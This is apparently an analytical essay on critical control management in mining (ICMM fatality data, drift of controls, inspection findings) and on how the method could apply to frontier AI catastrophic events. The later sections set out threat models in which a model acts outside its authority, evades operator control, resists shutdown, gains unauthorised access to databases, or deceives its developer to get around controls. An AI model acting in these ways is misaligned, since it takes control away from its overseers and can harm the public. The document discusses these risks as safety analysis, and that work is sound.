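√(37 + 28) ≈ 8

The number of incidents fell by nine, which is about 1.1 standard deviations. A change of at least this size, up or down, would happen about three times in ten even if the mines were exactly as safe as before.

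The increase in deaths that led ICMM to revise its guidance may not reflect a real change in safety either. Deaths rose by ten between 2022 and 2024, but the standard deviation of that difference is about nine, or somewhat more because one accident can kill several people.

The longer decline is far too large to be chance. Leaving out Brumadinho, members had 0.026 deaths per million hours from 2014 to 2018 (279 deaths) and 0.016 from 2020 to 2022 (122 deaths). Either everyday mining became safer at these companies or the set of companies in the data changed. CCM is one of several possible explanations for the decline.

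An experiment could separate them, but it would be slow. Suppose ICMM randomly assigned half of its members to use CCM and half not to, and each half would otherwise have about 20 deaths a year. If CCM cut deaths by a fifth, the experiment would need roughly 18 years to have a good chance of detecting the effect, or two to three years if CCM cut deaths by half. The existing data is probably good enough to cast doubt on a very large and immediate effect of the 2015 guide, but it could miss a modest one.

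### The deaths outside the trend

Everything so far concerns accidents that happen every year. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that ICMM's statistics give a misleading picture of rare ones. *Mining industry fatality statistics* (Hopkins, 2023) starts from the claim in ICMM's report for 2022 that deaths were trending downward, which is true only if Brumadinho is left out.

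The Brumadinho dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after extracting metal from ore. When it failed in 2019, the mud killed 270 people, 250 of them workers. Hopkins compares the first five years of ICMM's data with the last five. Deaths rose by more than a quarter, from 360 in 2012 to 2016 to 459 in 2018 to 2022. Without the 250 workers killed at Brumadinho, the second total is 209, a fall of 42%.

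Hopkins finds the rising trend as unsatisfactory as the falling one, since a single event determines it. Hopkins thinks exceptional disasters should be discussed separately and have separate policies. ICMM did this at first, discussing the disaster at length in its report for 2019 and still listing tailings among its priorities in the one for 2020. It wrote nothing about managing the risk in the next two. Hopkins worries that this contributes to the complacency that follows any disaster, when companies gradually drop expensive precautions because nothing has gone wrong for a while.

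ICMM's report for 2022 partly answers this. It describes targeting specific hazards on the basis of one year's deaths as "reactive" and favors building a general safety culture. That objection is reasonable, but the same report discusses vehicles and falling objects at length, and both had killed people that year. In practice, then, the hazards that got attention were the ones that had recently caused deaths.

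ICMM's data leaves out some deaths. In 2015 another tailings dam failed in Brazil, at a mine run by Samarco, and killed 19 people, including 14 workers. BHP and Vale each owned half of Samarco. BHP was an ICMM member but Samarco wasn't, so under ICMM's rules the deaths weren't counted for any member. Including the workers would have raised the total for 2015 from 60 to 74. The data includes Brumadinho only because Vale, which owned that dam, had joined ICMM by then.

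ICMM also counts only workers, so it leaves out the 20 residents who died downstream of Brumadinho. Hopkins wants the statistics to cover everyone an accident kills, or at least to mention deaths among non-workers in a footnote. The omission would matter much more for AI, because nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would never have worked for the developer.

The data doesn't extend beyond ICMM's members. Hopkins cites an estimate that about 90% of the world's miners work in very small mines, many of them illegal. Nobody knows how many miners die there, but Hopkins thinks the number is probably far higher than among ICMM's members.

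### Counting precursor events

ICMM's members had no catastrophic incident from 2020 to 2024, but that record would have been unsurprising even if the risk had not fallen. If a certain kind of disaster happens once every five years on average, the chance of a five-year period without one is about 37%. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the companies would need about 15 years in a row without one.

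Hopkins's remedy is to count precursor events, which are more frequent and less harmful than disasters but show that the risk of one has risen. The best example comes from air traffic control, where controllers have to keep aircraft a set distance apart and any failure to do so counts as a "breakdown of separation". The aircraft may be in no real danger of colliding, but at least one control has failed, and the controllers' organisation treats any rise in breakdowns as a serious concern. Oil and chemical companies similarly count leaks of flammable material.

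Hopkins suggests counting tailings dam failures whether or not anyone dies. One estimate is 35 minor failures a year worldwide, plus a handful of major ones. If minor failures fell by half, to about 17, the change would be about two and a half standard deviations, so a single year's data would be fairly good evidence of an improvement. A 10% reduction would take many years to detect. Hopkins also warns that the estimate is very imprecise and that companies probably underreport such failures.

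At a single mine, even minor dam failures are too rare for counting them to be useful, so Hopkins recommends counting failures of critical controls, because by definition each one significantly raises the risk of a disaster. Mines could also count how often conditions reach the higher levels of their trigger action response plans. Some of these events, such as water spilling over the top of a dam or movement in its wall, might be common enough across mines for ICMM to publish a combined trend.

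Publishing how often each critical control fails its checks is probably the most useful idea in the debate about whether CCM works, because companies that follow the method are already supposed to collect the data. Outsiders could then see whether the controls were becoming more reliable without waiting for a disaster. An AI company could publish the same data about its controls against a catastrophe that has never happened.

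However, a good precursor has to share its causes with the disaster and happen often enough to show a trend. Minor injuries are a poor precursor because what causes sprained ankles has little to do with what makes a dam collapse. Hopkins notes that large oil companies publish only their biggest leaks, perhaps one or two a year each, which is too few. A mine that inspects its controls carefully will also find more failures than one that doesn't, so a low count can mean either good controls or poor inspection.

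### El Teniente and Grasberg

ICMM's data for 2025 include catastrophic incidents for the first time since Brumadinho. On 8 September, about 800,000 tonnes of wet material flooded the Grasberg Block Cave mine in Indonesia and killed seven workers (*Freeport Indonesia says investigation concluded on Grasberg incident*). The mine's parent company, Freeport-McMoRan, is an ICMM member.

Five weeks earlier, on 31 July, six contract workers had died at El Teniente in Chile, the world's largest underground copper mine. Its owner, Codelco, is also a member. An earthquake of about magnitude 4.3 triggered a rock burst, in which rock under great pressure suddenly shatters into a tunnel.

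These two events account for a third of the year's deaths, and they also distort other statistics. Contractors made up 27 of the 39 dead (69%) but worked 59% of the hours, which OGN News treats as a sign of poor oversight. If all 13 people killed in the two events were contractors, then contractors made up 14 of the other 26 deaths (54%), slightly less than their share of the hours.

Falls of ground and sudden floods are well-known dangers in underground mining, and CCM should work best against them. But Codelco's chairman, Máximo Pacheco, called the collapse at El Teniente "a new phenomenon" that overwhelmed the tunnel supports, according to Thomas (2025), in *FT Live*. If he is right, the mine's controls were in place but too weak for an event nobody had designed them to withstand.

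According to Reuters' *Chilean copper miner Codelco, contractors fined after deadly mine collapse* (2026), labour inspectors said that Codelco had no complete written procedure showing how it used seismic warnings to decide whether to stop work. Codelco responded that its seismic alert system was active on the day of the collapse, and it appealed the fine of about $20,000. Both statements could be true, because a mine can have a working alarm without having decided in advance what people must do when it goes off.

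El Teniente had also had a warning, a rock burst in July 2023, two years before the fatal one. According to *Codelco sacks executives after El Teniente audit*, Codelco's auditors looked into the 2023 burst after the 2025 disaster and found "serious breaches of duty" by executives, including in the company's reports to the mining regulator. Codelco removed three senior executives in February 2026. In its *Declaración pública* (2026), the regulator, Sernageomin, referred to serious inconsistencies in the technical information it had received and demanded all the documents.

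The two rock bursts may have had different causes, and accurate reports on the first might not have prevented the second. But the 2023 event looks like the kind of precursor Hopkins wants companies to count, and the regulator had unreliable information about it for more than two years. Somebody outside the company would therefore need to check published counts of precursor events.

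## Why do known controls still fail, and how do they decay?

Companies usually already know about the control that fails in a fatal accident. ICMM sorted 26 of its members' fatal incidents in 2025 by the main failure in their controls. According to CIM Magazine, it attributed 19 to poor execution, meaning the control existed but people did not carry it out effectively. Five involved a badly designed control, and only two involved a control that was absent or nobody had identified.

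The total matches the number of single-death incidents that year, so the sorting may leave out the disasters at El Teniente and Grasberg. For single-death incidents, the sorting supports ICMM's assumption that most serious events come from failing to implement known controls.

"Execution" is hard to separate from design, though. *Review of all fatal accidents in Queensland mines and quarries* (Brady, 2019), a study for the state government, describes a bus that crossed to the wrong side of a mine road, hit an earth bank that did not meet the required standard, and rolled over. A passenger who was not wearing a seatbelt was thrown out and died. The mine relied on the driver to make sure everyone wore a belt, but the driver could not see the passengers' belts from the driver's seat, and the mine had not fitted the optional seatbelt alarms. An investigator could blame the driver's execution,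 or the design of a control that required the driver to get out and look.

Design also plays a larger role in Queensland's figures. Since 2012, mines there have had to report every accident that kills someone or puts them in hospital, and to classify what went wrong. In 45% of cases the mine had a control but it was inadequate for the hazard, and in 36% nobody had identified the hazard. Cases where people bypassed a control or failed to enforce it were less common.

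The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Queensland's include quarries and small mines, consist mostly of non-fatal accidents, and rely on the mines to classify their own failures. The difference still matters for CCM because checking known controls more carefully would deal with most of ICMM's 26 incidents, but not with the third or more of Queensland's serious accidents in which nobody had identified the hazard.

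### Estimating reliability from accidents

Selleck, Hassall and Cattani (2022), in *Determining the Reliability of Critical Controls in Construction Projects*, tried to measure how often critical controls work. They collected 186 investigation reports from four construction companies, based in Australia, South Africa, Canada and the United States, and rejected five that lacked detail. Every incident had killed someone or could have. Four safety professionals, one from each company, judged whether each relevant control had been in place and whether it was good enough to prevent the event. They discussed the ratings until they agreed.

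The results cover 119 critical controls for lifting, mobile equipment, work at height and stored energy, such as electricity or pressure. On average, people had implemented a control in 57% of the cases that called for it, and it was effective in 41%. The study multiplies the two:

Reliability = Implementation × Effectiveness = 0.57 × 0.41 ≈ 23%

The study's abstract gives 42% instead, without explaining the difference. The study's formula for effectiveness is also confusing. It divides by all the occasions that called for a control, including those when the control was absent, so multiplying the result by implementation would count the absent controls twice. But the results describe effectiveness as performance "when implemented", and 23% is the right figure under that definition.

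Results varied widely around these averages. For lifting work, companies had implemented competence controls, such as using trained crane operators, in 82% of cases, but these were effective only 28% of the time. Anyone checking only that such a control existed would usually have passed it. For stored energy, companies had implemented none of the monitoring controls, such as checking that a pressurised system stayed within its limits.

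Engineered controls were in place more often than other types (73% of cases, compared with 47% to 54%). Once in place, they were only slightly more effective than procedures, at 48% compared with 45%. Procedures for lifting were the most effective of all, at 79%. These results count against the usual ranking of controls, which puts equipment well above procedures, but the evidence is weak because every case in the study comes from an incident report.

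Selleck and colleagues acknowledge that this makes controls look less reliable than they are. As an invented example, suppose a control is needed 1,000 times and works 950 times. Most of the 50 failures do no harm, because another control works or nobody is in the way. A few incidents happen even though this control worked, because something else failed.

| | Control worked | Control failed | Total |
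|---|---|---|---|
| Times the work called for it | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Times an incident followed | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The true reliability is 95%, but an analyst who reads the 25 incident reports will see a control that worked in five of them, or 20%. In general, if *r* is the true reliability, *a* is the chance of an incident when the control works, and *b* is the chance when it fails:

Apparent reliability = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

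In the example, *a* is about 0.5% and *b* is 40%, so an apparent reliability of 23% would correspond to a true reliability of about 96%. If the control made no difference to the chance of an incident, *a* would equal *b* and the true reliability would also be 23%. An analyst cannot tell from incident reports alone which figure is closer to the truth.

The same problem affects comparisons between controls. A control with no backup will look worse than an equally reliable control that has one, because its failures are more likely to cause incidents. The study is more useful as a guide to how controls fail. The absence or ineffectiveness of each of the 119 controls was a primary cause of at least one incident, which is reasonable evidence that the companies had chosen controls that matter.

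### What inspectors find

Estimating a failure rate properly requires checks at places where nothing has gone wrong. Regulators' inspections come closest, and those by the New South Wales Resources Regulator are especially relevant because it assesses critical controls by name. It checks separately whether a mine has documented a control and whether it has implemented it.

In June 2024, gas ignited at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland. The workers got out, but the fire grew until the operator had to seal the mine. Inspectors in New South Wales then visited eight underground coal mines with methane in their seams. NSW Resources Regulator's *Coal mines* (2024) lists 464 "findings", one for each of the 58 questions the inspectors worked through at each mine. They recorded enforcement action on 43 of the findings, or about 9%.

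That 9% is probably the closest figure to a failure rate that the regulator has published. It is rough because some questions were about whether the mine had considered a problem rather than whether a control worked. The mines had also just heard about Grosvenor, so they may have been unusually careful.

Inspectors found that the weak controls were the ones a mine would need after an explosion or fire. No mine had worked out the order in which it would seal its openings, and some planned to have people do this within range of a second blast. Several had not considered how to inspect and test the equipment. Inspectors found no problems with the controls on frictional ignition, including the shearer's picks and sprays. Ventilation was appropriate at every mine, and methane levels were within their target range.

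One mine had reserved some sampling tubes for monitoring gas after any incident, when the power underground might be off. It later reassigned them while sealing off part of the workings. This is a clear example of control drift, the gradually widening gap between how a control is specified and how it works in practice.

The pattern probably arises because miners get feedback on ventilation every shift, since gas readings rise if it is inadequate, but get none on an emergency seal until there is an emergency. If so, the controls that matter only in a disaster are the most likely to be out of order when it comes, and a company has to create the feedback itself through tests and drills.

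Inspectors also found a control against one danger that could cause another. Some mines inject resins to strengthen the coal and rock, and these resins heat up as they set. At some mines the resin could exceed the temperature at which the coal starts to heat itself uncontrollably. Checking that the resin held up the roof would not have revealed this.

A broader campaign earlier that winter produced worse results. Over two weeks, 44 inspectors visited 136 sites unannounced, according to NSW Resources' *Regulator's annual high-visibility campaign targets incident prevention* (2024). They looked for controls that would prevent a repeat of incidents from the previous 12 months. The counts below come from NSW Resources Regulator's *Mine safety high visibility campaign 2024* (2024).

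| Type of site | Inspected | Received a notice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| Larger metal mines and quarries | 39 | 33 | 85% |
| Small mines and quarries | 56 | 52 | 93% |
| All | 136 | 106 | 78% |

Inspectors could issue a notice for a single missing guard rail, so these shares are much higher than the failure rate of individual controls. Only four sites received the most serious kind of notice, which prohibits an activity. Even so, inspectors were looking for known problems and found something wrong at most sites.

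Some of the checks were faulty. At small sites, the checklists workers used before starting a machine sometimes covered the parts that affect maintenance but left out guards, warning devices and emergency stops. Many workers did not know what to do if one of these was out of order. Many sites also had conveyor belts that workers could adjust only with the guards off, so even a diligent worker had to bypass the control to do the job.

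The regulator's later totals are harder to interpret. NSW Resources Regulator's *Quarterly safety report released for January to March 2026* records 889 new assessments, down from 1,049 in the previous quarter, but 583 safety notices, up from 541. Safety at the mines may have worsened, or inspectors may have become stricter or chosen worse sites.

### Known faults in Queensland

Between January 2000 and July 2019, 47 people died in accidents at Queensland's mines and quarries. Brady found that most of the deaths involved at least one failed or absent control that could have prevented them. In 17 cases, the person who died had made no error. Supervision was inadequate or absent in 25 of the 32 cases where the task required it.

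In ten cases, people knew about a fault and took no action, and nine deaths followed known near misses. At Hyde Park Station in 2008, people at several levels knew that a truck had faulty brakes. It rolled backwards into a tree, and nobody reported the incident or acted on it. The next day the truck rolled backwards into a gate and killed a worker.

People already knew about the problem with the brakes, so another inspection would not have helped. The site needed a stop trigger, a level of performance, fixed in advance, at which the truck had to come out of service. However, this company had no process for reporting defects and no safety management system of its own. CCM would have required taking the truck out of service, but a company like that would be unlikely to adopt or follow CCM.

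Mines also tended to respond to accidents with weak controls. After 62% of serious accidents, the only corrective actions they reported were administrative, such as a new procedure or a reminder. One read "Raise awareness of risk in toolbox meeting." Mines reported stronger actions, such as removing the hazard, isolating it or adding equipment, in fewer than 30% of cases. They may have done more than they reported, but a senior person in the industry also told Brady that falling back on procedures was only natural because the industry emphasizes them so much.

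Each new procedure brings more paperwork, and many people told Brady that paperwork kept them at their desks when they should have been out watching the work. A company that responds to a failed control by adding a procedure may therefore be less likely to notice when the next control fails.

Brady's best-known claim is that Queensland mining has a "fatality cycle". The number of deaths in the previous 12 months repeatedly rose and fell between zero and six. Brady suggests that several deaths in quick succession make the industry vigilant, and that this vigilance fades as accidents stop. Hopkins accepts the cycle and puts its length at roughly two years. He also cites some evidence of an about ten-year cycle in oil and gas.

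Brady acknowledges that the Queensland cycle could be a coincidence, and chance alone could easily produce that range. If deaths occurred at random at the average rate of 2.4 a year, about 9% of years would have none, or roughly two of the 19 full financial years, and only one did. A 12-month period with at least six deaths would also be more likely than not.

Brady describes quiet periods as the industry "banking fatalities" for later. That would be true if vigilance fades during a quiet year and makes the next one more dangerous, but if the deaths are random, a quiet year has no effect on the next. The data is too sparse to settle this.

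Brady's argument about high potential incidents has a similar weakness. For 15 years, mines reported about 23 of these incidents per million hours worked, which Brady takes as a sign that they were not removing hazards. But at that rate a miner would report one or two in a 30-year career, and Brady thinks the real number is much higher. If most incidents go unreported, the steady rate may only show that reporting habits did not change. The rising rate of serious accidents is better evidence that controls were not improving, because hospital admissions are harder to hide.

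### How a control drifts

Brady offers drift as a hypothesis to explain these patterns, mostly following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote *Drift into Failure* (2011). Drift starts when someone finds a quicker way to do a job. They consider whether it is safe, and from the information they have, it seems to be. They notice the time saved immediately, but any added danger is invisible unless there is an accident. So they do it again, other people copy it, and it becomes the normal way to work, which the next shortcut then builds on.

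Earlier researchers had described parts of this process. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist, argued in 1997 that pressure to cut costs and people's preference for less effort push work towards the limit of what is safe, and that people may not see the limit until they cross it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights and come to accept it as the shuttles kept returning safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

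Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, examined how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Units had adapted the rules to suit their own work, while assuming that everyone else still followed the originals. Snook called this practical drift. It is especially dangerous when controls are supposed to back each other up, because the people running each one may become less careful if they believe the others work.

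Small declines in individual controls can greatly increase the chance that they all fail together. Suppose four independent controls each fail 5% of the time. All four then fail together 6.25 times in a million. If each control drifts until it fails 20% of the time, all four fail together 1,600 times in a million, which is 256 times as often. Each control still works four times out of five, so nobody running one of them would be much alarmed.

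Parts of the theory have much better support than others.

| Claim | Evidence from mining and construction |
|---|---|
| People tolerate weakened controls | Fairly good. Brady found ten deaths with known faults; Selleck and colleagues found several incidents in which crews and supervisors tolerated worn-down barriers or alarms |
| Pressure to finish work leads people to skip controls | Fairly good, but from investigators' accounts after incidents. In one case, workers isolated the wrong system because the "crew were waiting to start" |
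| Small lapses combine to cause deaths | Good for individual accidents, though analysts looked only at cases that ended badly |
| Controls get steadily weaker over time | Weak. There are individual examples, such as the reassigned gas tubes, but no repeated measurements of the same controls |
| Vigilance rises after deaths and then fades | Weak. The fatality cycle fits, but so does chance |

The fourth claim is the most important for CCM. After an accident, a control that has drifted looks much like one that never worked. The earth bank that the bus hit, for example, may have been below standard when it was built. Repeated checks address drift, but a proper test before work begins would catch a control that never worked. A company that assumes all its failures come from drift could check a bad control every week for years.

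Dekker also makes a stronger claim, that a complex system can fail because of how its parts interact, even when no part fails. If that is common, CCM has a serious gap, since it mostly verifies controls one at a time. The resin that could overheat coal is an example of such an interaction, but most of Brady's cases are simpler. Brady criticises investigators for looking for broken components, yet describes faulty brakes, missing barriers and untrained workers, and says the causes of the deaths were mostly "banal". Checking the components would have helped a good deal in accidents like these.

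### When the checks decay

Verification, which is meant to catch drift, can itself drift because people also do it under time pressure. Selleck describes how this tends to happen in *Where organisations fail in critical risk management*, an article from AIHS, Australia's professional body for health and safety. A company identifies its critical controls and turns them into checklists. Managers know that people make mistakes, so they add two more layers of checking. The checks become repetitive, and people do them to meet a quota. Workers come to see them as a waste of time and fill in the checklists superficially.

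The company's dashboard may look better as this happens. Suppose supervisors have to do 200 checks a month. They could rush through all 200 and find two faults, or do 150 properly and find 15. A manager who sees only how many checks were completed will prefer the first result, even though it leaves more faults in place. Selleck points out that such dashboards measure participation in a safety programme, and that managers mistake this for a measure of risk.

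Selleck estimates that up to 45% of critical controls may be absent or ineffective. The article gives no basis for this number, and if it comes from incident reports, it has the same bias as the 2022 study. The description of how checks decay is also a practitioner's observation rather than a measurement, but it fits what Brady heard about paperwork and what inspectors found on the checklists at small mines.

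Selleck's main recommendation is to do fewer checks and report different results. A company should decide how often to verify each control based on the work involved, instead of checking it every time a task relies on it. Managers should then receive reports on each control's integrity, meaning how well it meets its standard. After the deaths in 2025, ICMM similarly advised companies to test in the field whether a control will perform when needed, and not just check that it exists.

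Wilkinson, who drew on visits to ten Queensland mines and quarries, likewise wants a clear picture of the "health" of controls without the paperwork. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wilkinson argues that companies need both active monitoring, which finds weak controls before an incident, and reactive monitoring, which finds them afterwards.

Clearer rules on exceptions might also help. Selleck and colleagues found that workers often treat rules as guidance and adapt them to get the job done. Some adaptation is inevitable, since no procedure fits every situation. The researchers recommend that companies give clear directions for handling deviations, and mention tolerance limits for each control as one option.

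Brady concentrates instead on reporting, and recommends that mines copy "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control, which treat small failures as warnings and worry when few people report any. The regulator would judge mines' reporting culture by how many high potential incidents they report, and their safety by their serious accidents. This would reduce the incentive to hide near misses, although a mine could still improve its score by reporting trivial ones.

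None of these sources shows that its recommendations slow the decay of controls. A company could test whether they do by having outsiders repeat a random sample of its checks without warning. If supervisors report faults in 1% of checks and the outsiders find them in 9%, the routine checks are missing most of the faults. Repeating this every few months on the same controls would also measure drift directly, which is missing from the research so far.

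## Which frontier AI events would the method be built around?

In step 2 of CCM, a mining company describes each material unwanted event by naming the hazard, how it could escape and the consequences. "Friction at the shearer ignites methane, and the explosion kills people underground" includes all three. The wording matters because the company then draws its bowtie around the event.

"AI causes a catastrophe" is too broad to build the method around, as "mining causes a disaster" would be, because it names only a consequence. A terrorist misusing a model, a spy stealing one and a model ignoring its instructions are events with different causes that need different controls, so a single bowtie diagram could not usefully cover all three.

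AI companies mostly organise their frontier safety frameworks around capability thresholds, which are more precise but describe hazards rather than events. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes them as abilities that could enable extreme harm if a company deployed the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. Finding that a model has this ability is like finding that a coal seam is gassy. It is a good reason to prepare for an explosion, but no gas has escaped yet.

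Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same distinction, treating the capability as the hazard. Thresholds are still useful in CCM because a company can use them to determine when an event has become possible and its controls need to be working.

### Four candidate events

A company that builds frontier models could reasonably start with these four.

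| Event | Hazard | How it escapes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon assistance | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A deployed model gives a malicious user decisive help | An attack causes mass casualties |
| Infrastructure attack | Ability to find and exploit flaws in software | Someone uses the model to break into systems that run power, water or hospitals | Long outages kill people and cause billions of dollars in damage |
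| Weight theft | A dangerous model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | An outsider, an employee or the model itself copies them out of the company's systems | Other people run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get it back |
| Unauthorised action | A model with wide access to computer systems | The model acts outside its authority, and its operators cannot stop it promptly | The model damages critical systems, or people lose control of it for good |

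Some of these words need definitions before anyone can use them. Help is "decisive" if the attempt would probably have failed without it. "Promptly" has to mean before the model can do serious damage, and how long that takes depends on the model's access. If a model could delete a hospital's records in a minute, an hour would be too slow.

Chin places the weapon event later, when someone releases a chemical or biological agent. That suits a government, but by then the AI company can no longer act. Placing the event at the point when the model gives help separates what the company can prevent from what police, laboratories and hospitals would have to handle afterwards. But the company may never find out whether its model's help was decisive, and some of the plots the model helped would have failed anyway.

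Weight theft is the oddest of the four events because it hurts nobody until someone uses the model. It is treated as a separate event, rather than only as a cause in the bowties for weapon assistance and infrastructure attack, because it defeats every control that depends on the company running the model. That makes it a common-cause failure for both bowties, and it is probably irreversible. East Coast Coal similarly treats a mine collapse as a separate hazard even though an explosion can cause one. A company that publishes its weights has no theft to prevent, but it has chosen the same consequence, so its decision to publish deserves at least as much scrutiny.

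Milder versions of unauthorised action seem to have happened already. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

### What laws and the industry list

California's frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has the most exact definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count in full, so an incident that badly hurt 51 people and killed nobody would qualify. The model must also be doing one of three things:

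- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It takes its definition of "systemic risk" from the Act. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. But the Code names four risks that companies must always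 assess, and requires them to write scenarios for each. These scenarios are the closest thing in any of these documents to a mining event statement.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three areas of emerging consensus, and all its members' frameworks covered at least two of them in June 2025.

| Candidate event | SB 53 | EU Code | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon assistance | Included | Included | Included |
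| Infrastructure attack | Included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Included | Included |
| Weight theft | Not a catastrophic risk in itself; a "critical safety incident" if it leads to death or injury | A source of risk | Not one of the three areas |
| Unauthorised action | Included as evading control, or as a crime without human oversight | Included as "loss of control" | Included as "advanced autonomous behavior" |

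SB 53's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step is arguably overseeing it, so the definition might exclude an attack that blacked out a city. The legislature may not have intended this, because the law's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers. A company using CCM should include both kinds of attack, since the damage to a power station is the same either way.

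A theft of model weights also doesn't count under the law until someone is hurt, whereas under CCM it would count as soon as the weights were stolen, when there might still be time to warn people.

The EU's fourth named risk is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful people believe and do. Neither SB 53 nor the Forum lists it.

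Otherwise the lists are very similar. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that Chinese frameworks also cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they see an emerging global consensus. But these documents draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the lists are complete than it would be if each list had been drawn up independently. The EU Code's choice of four risks took account of international approaches, and Chin chose three of the six risks in his paper because AI companies already test for them. If everyone started from the same few threats, they could all have missed the same event.

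### How severe an event has to be

An AI company choosing its threshold for a material unwanted event would find precedents that differ enormously.

| Source | Threshold |
|---|---|
| East Coast Coal | Three deaths in one event |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| UK National Risk Register, for a "catastrophic" event | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage |
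| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage; no agreed definition |
| Koessler and Schuett | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order |
| EU Code | No number |

The British figures come from the Forum's report, which offers them as an example of how governments classify disasters.

SB 53's threshold is probably the best starting point. Many of the companies concerned already have to assess risks at that level, and all four candidate events could exceed it. Zhang and colleagues use a similar threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and note that it fits the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. If the threshold were several million deaths, infrastructure attacks would probably drop off the list, because even a terrible blackout is unlikely to kill that many people.

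A low threshold puts an attack with 60 casualties on the same list as a pandemic. The company should therefore record the maximum foreseeable loss for each event and require stronger controls for the worse ones, as the mining scale does with its grades of severity.

Past losses would be a poor substitute for the maximum possible loss. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which Chin describes as one of the worst biological attacks in history, killed five people and infected 17 others, well below SB 53's threshold. A company that judged weapon assistance by that record would leave it off its list of events, although a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than anthrax letters.

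Judging by consequence also helps when people disagree about probability. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a model-assisted attack that kills a million people at one in 100, and another puts it at one in 100,000. Their expected losses are 10,000 and 10 deaths a year, so they would rank the risk very differently. As with a rare mine explosion, a decade without such an attack would do little to show who was right. But both experts can already agree that the event belongs on the list.

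Even with that agreement, how much the company should spend on preventing the attack still depends partly on how likely it is. Probability also plays some part in deciding which events make the list. SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", and the Forum wants a "credible pathway to extreme harm", though it accepts that a credible risk can be unlikely. Without a test of this kind, anyone could add an event by imagining a severe enough outcome.

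The Forum's criteria also include "heightened marginal risk", meaning that the model must add to the risk existing tools already pose. This is sensible when the existing tool is a search engine. But if a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, each company could argue that its own model adds little, and all of them could drop the event. The Forum warns of "risk creep" when companies judge safety by comparison with the current level of risk. In mining, a mine must control its methane even if the neighbouring mine has methane too. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it excludes information that is publicly available in similar form only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models.

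### Events missing from the list

Mining companies base their lists largely on past accidents. ICMM's guide gives 15 typical events "based on historical analysis". AI has had few serious accidents and no catastrophe on the scale of these thresholds. The Forum acknowledges that AI companies, unlike established industries, have limited evidence about how extreme harm might occur. A list based on argument could therefore omit an event that later happens, and include others that never will.

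ICMM's rule that companies must include rare but foreseeable events partly answers this. A mining company can foresee lightning igniting methane even if it has never happened at its mine, because people understand how both behave. Three of the AI events are foreseeable in much the same way, because AI's contribution is new but the rest of the pathway is familiar. The anthrax attacker had sophisticated equipment and knew how to grow and purify spores, and a model might supply that knowledge to someone who lacks it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant without modern AI. Spies and criminals have long stolen valuable files.

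This answer is less convincing for unauthorised action. In 2025 the Forum called the risks from autonomous behaviour "entirely novel". The recent incidents make the event easier to foresee, but breaking into a database is very different from resisting every attempt to shut the model down. Chin notes that arguments about the most extreme version, in which a superintelligent AI takes over, usually leave out the physical steps, and his own example comes from a work of fiction. Operators could at least observe the narrower event in the table, provided the model does not hide it.

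Even an industry with a long history can leave one of its worst dangers off its list. ICMM's 15 events do not include tailings dam failures, although such dams had been failing for decades. The Samarco and Brumadinho disasters happened after the list was published. The list covered only typical events, and companies were free to add others.

The gaps are likely to be bigger for AI. A frontier model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot work through every use the way a mine can work through its equipment. Some of the threats are people, who may choose a method because the developer isn't watching for it.

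An AI company would therefore need a routine for adding events. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to providing one. Besides the four named risks, companies must look for others across health, safety, security, rights and society, using information from serious incidents and near misses. They also agree to consider trends in research and adoption, because waiting for complete evidence could mean acting too late. SB 53 has no comparable process. From 2027, a state department will recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

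California could help to build the accident history that AI lacks. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Most kinds of incident qualify only after someone has been harmed, but California also counts a useful precursor, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

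### Slow and diffuse harms

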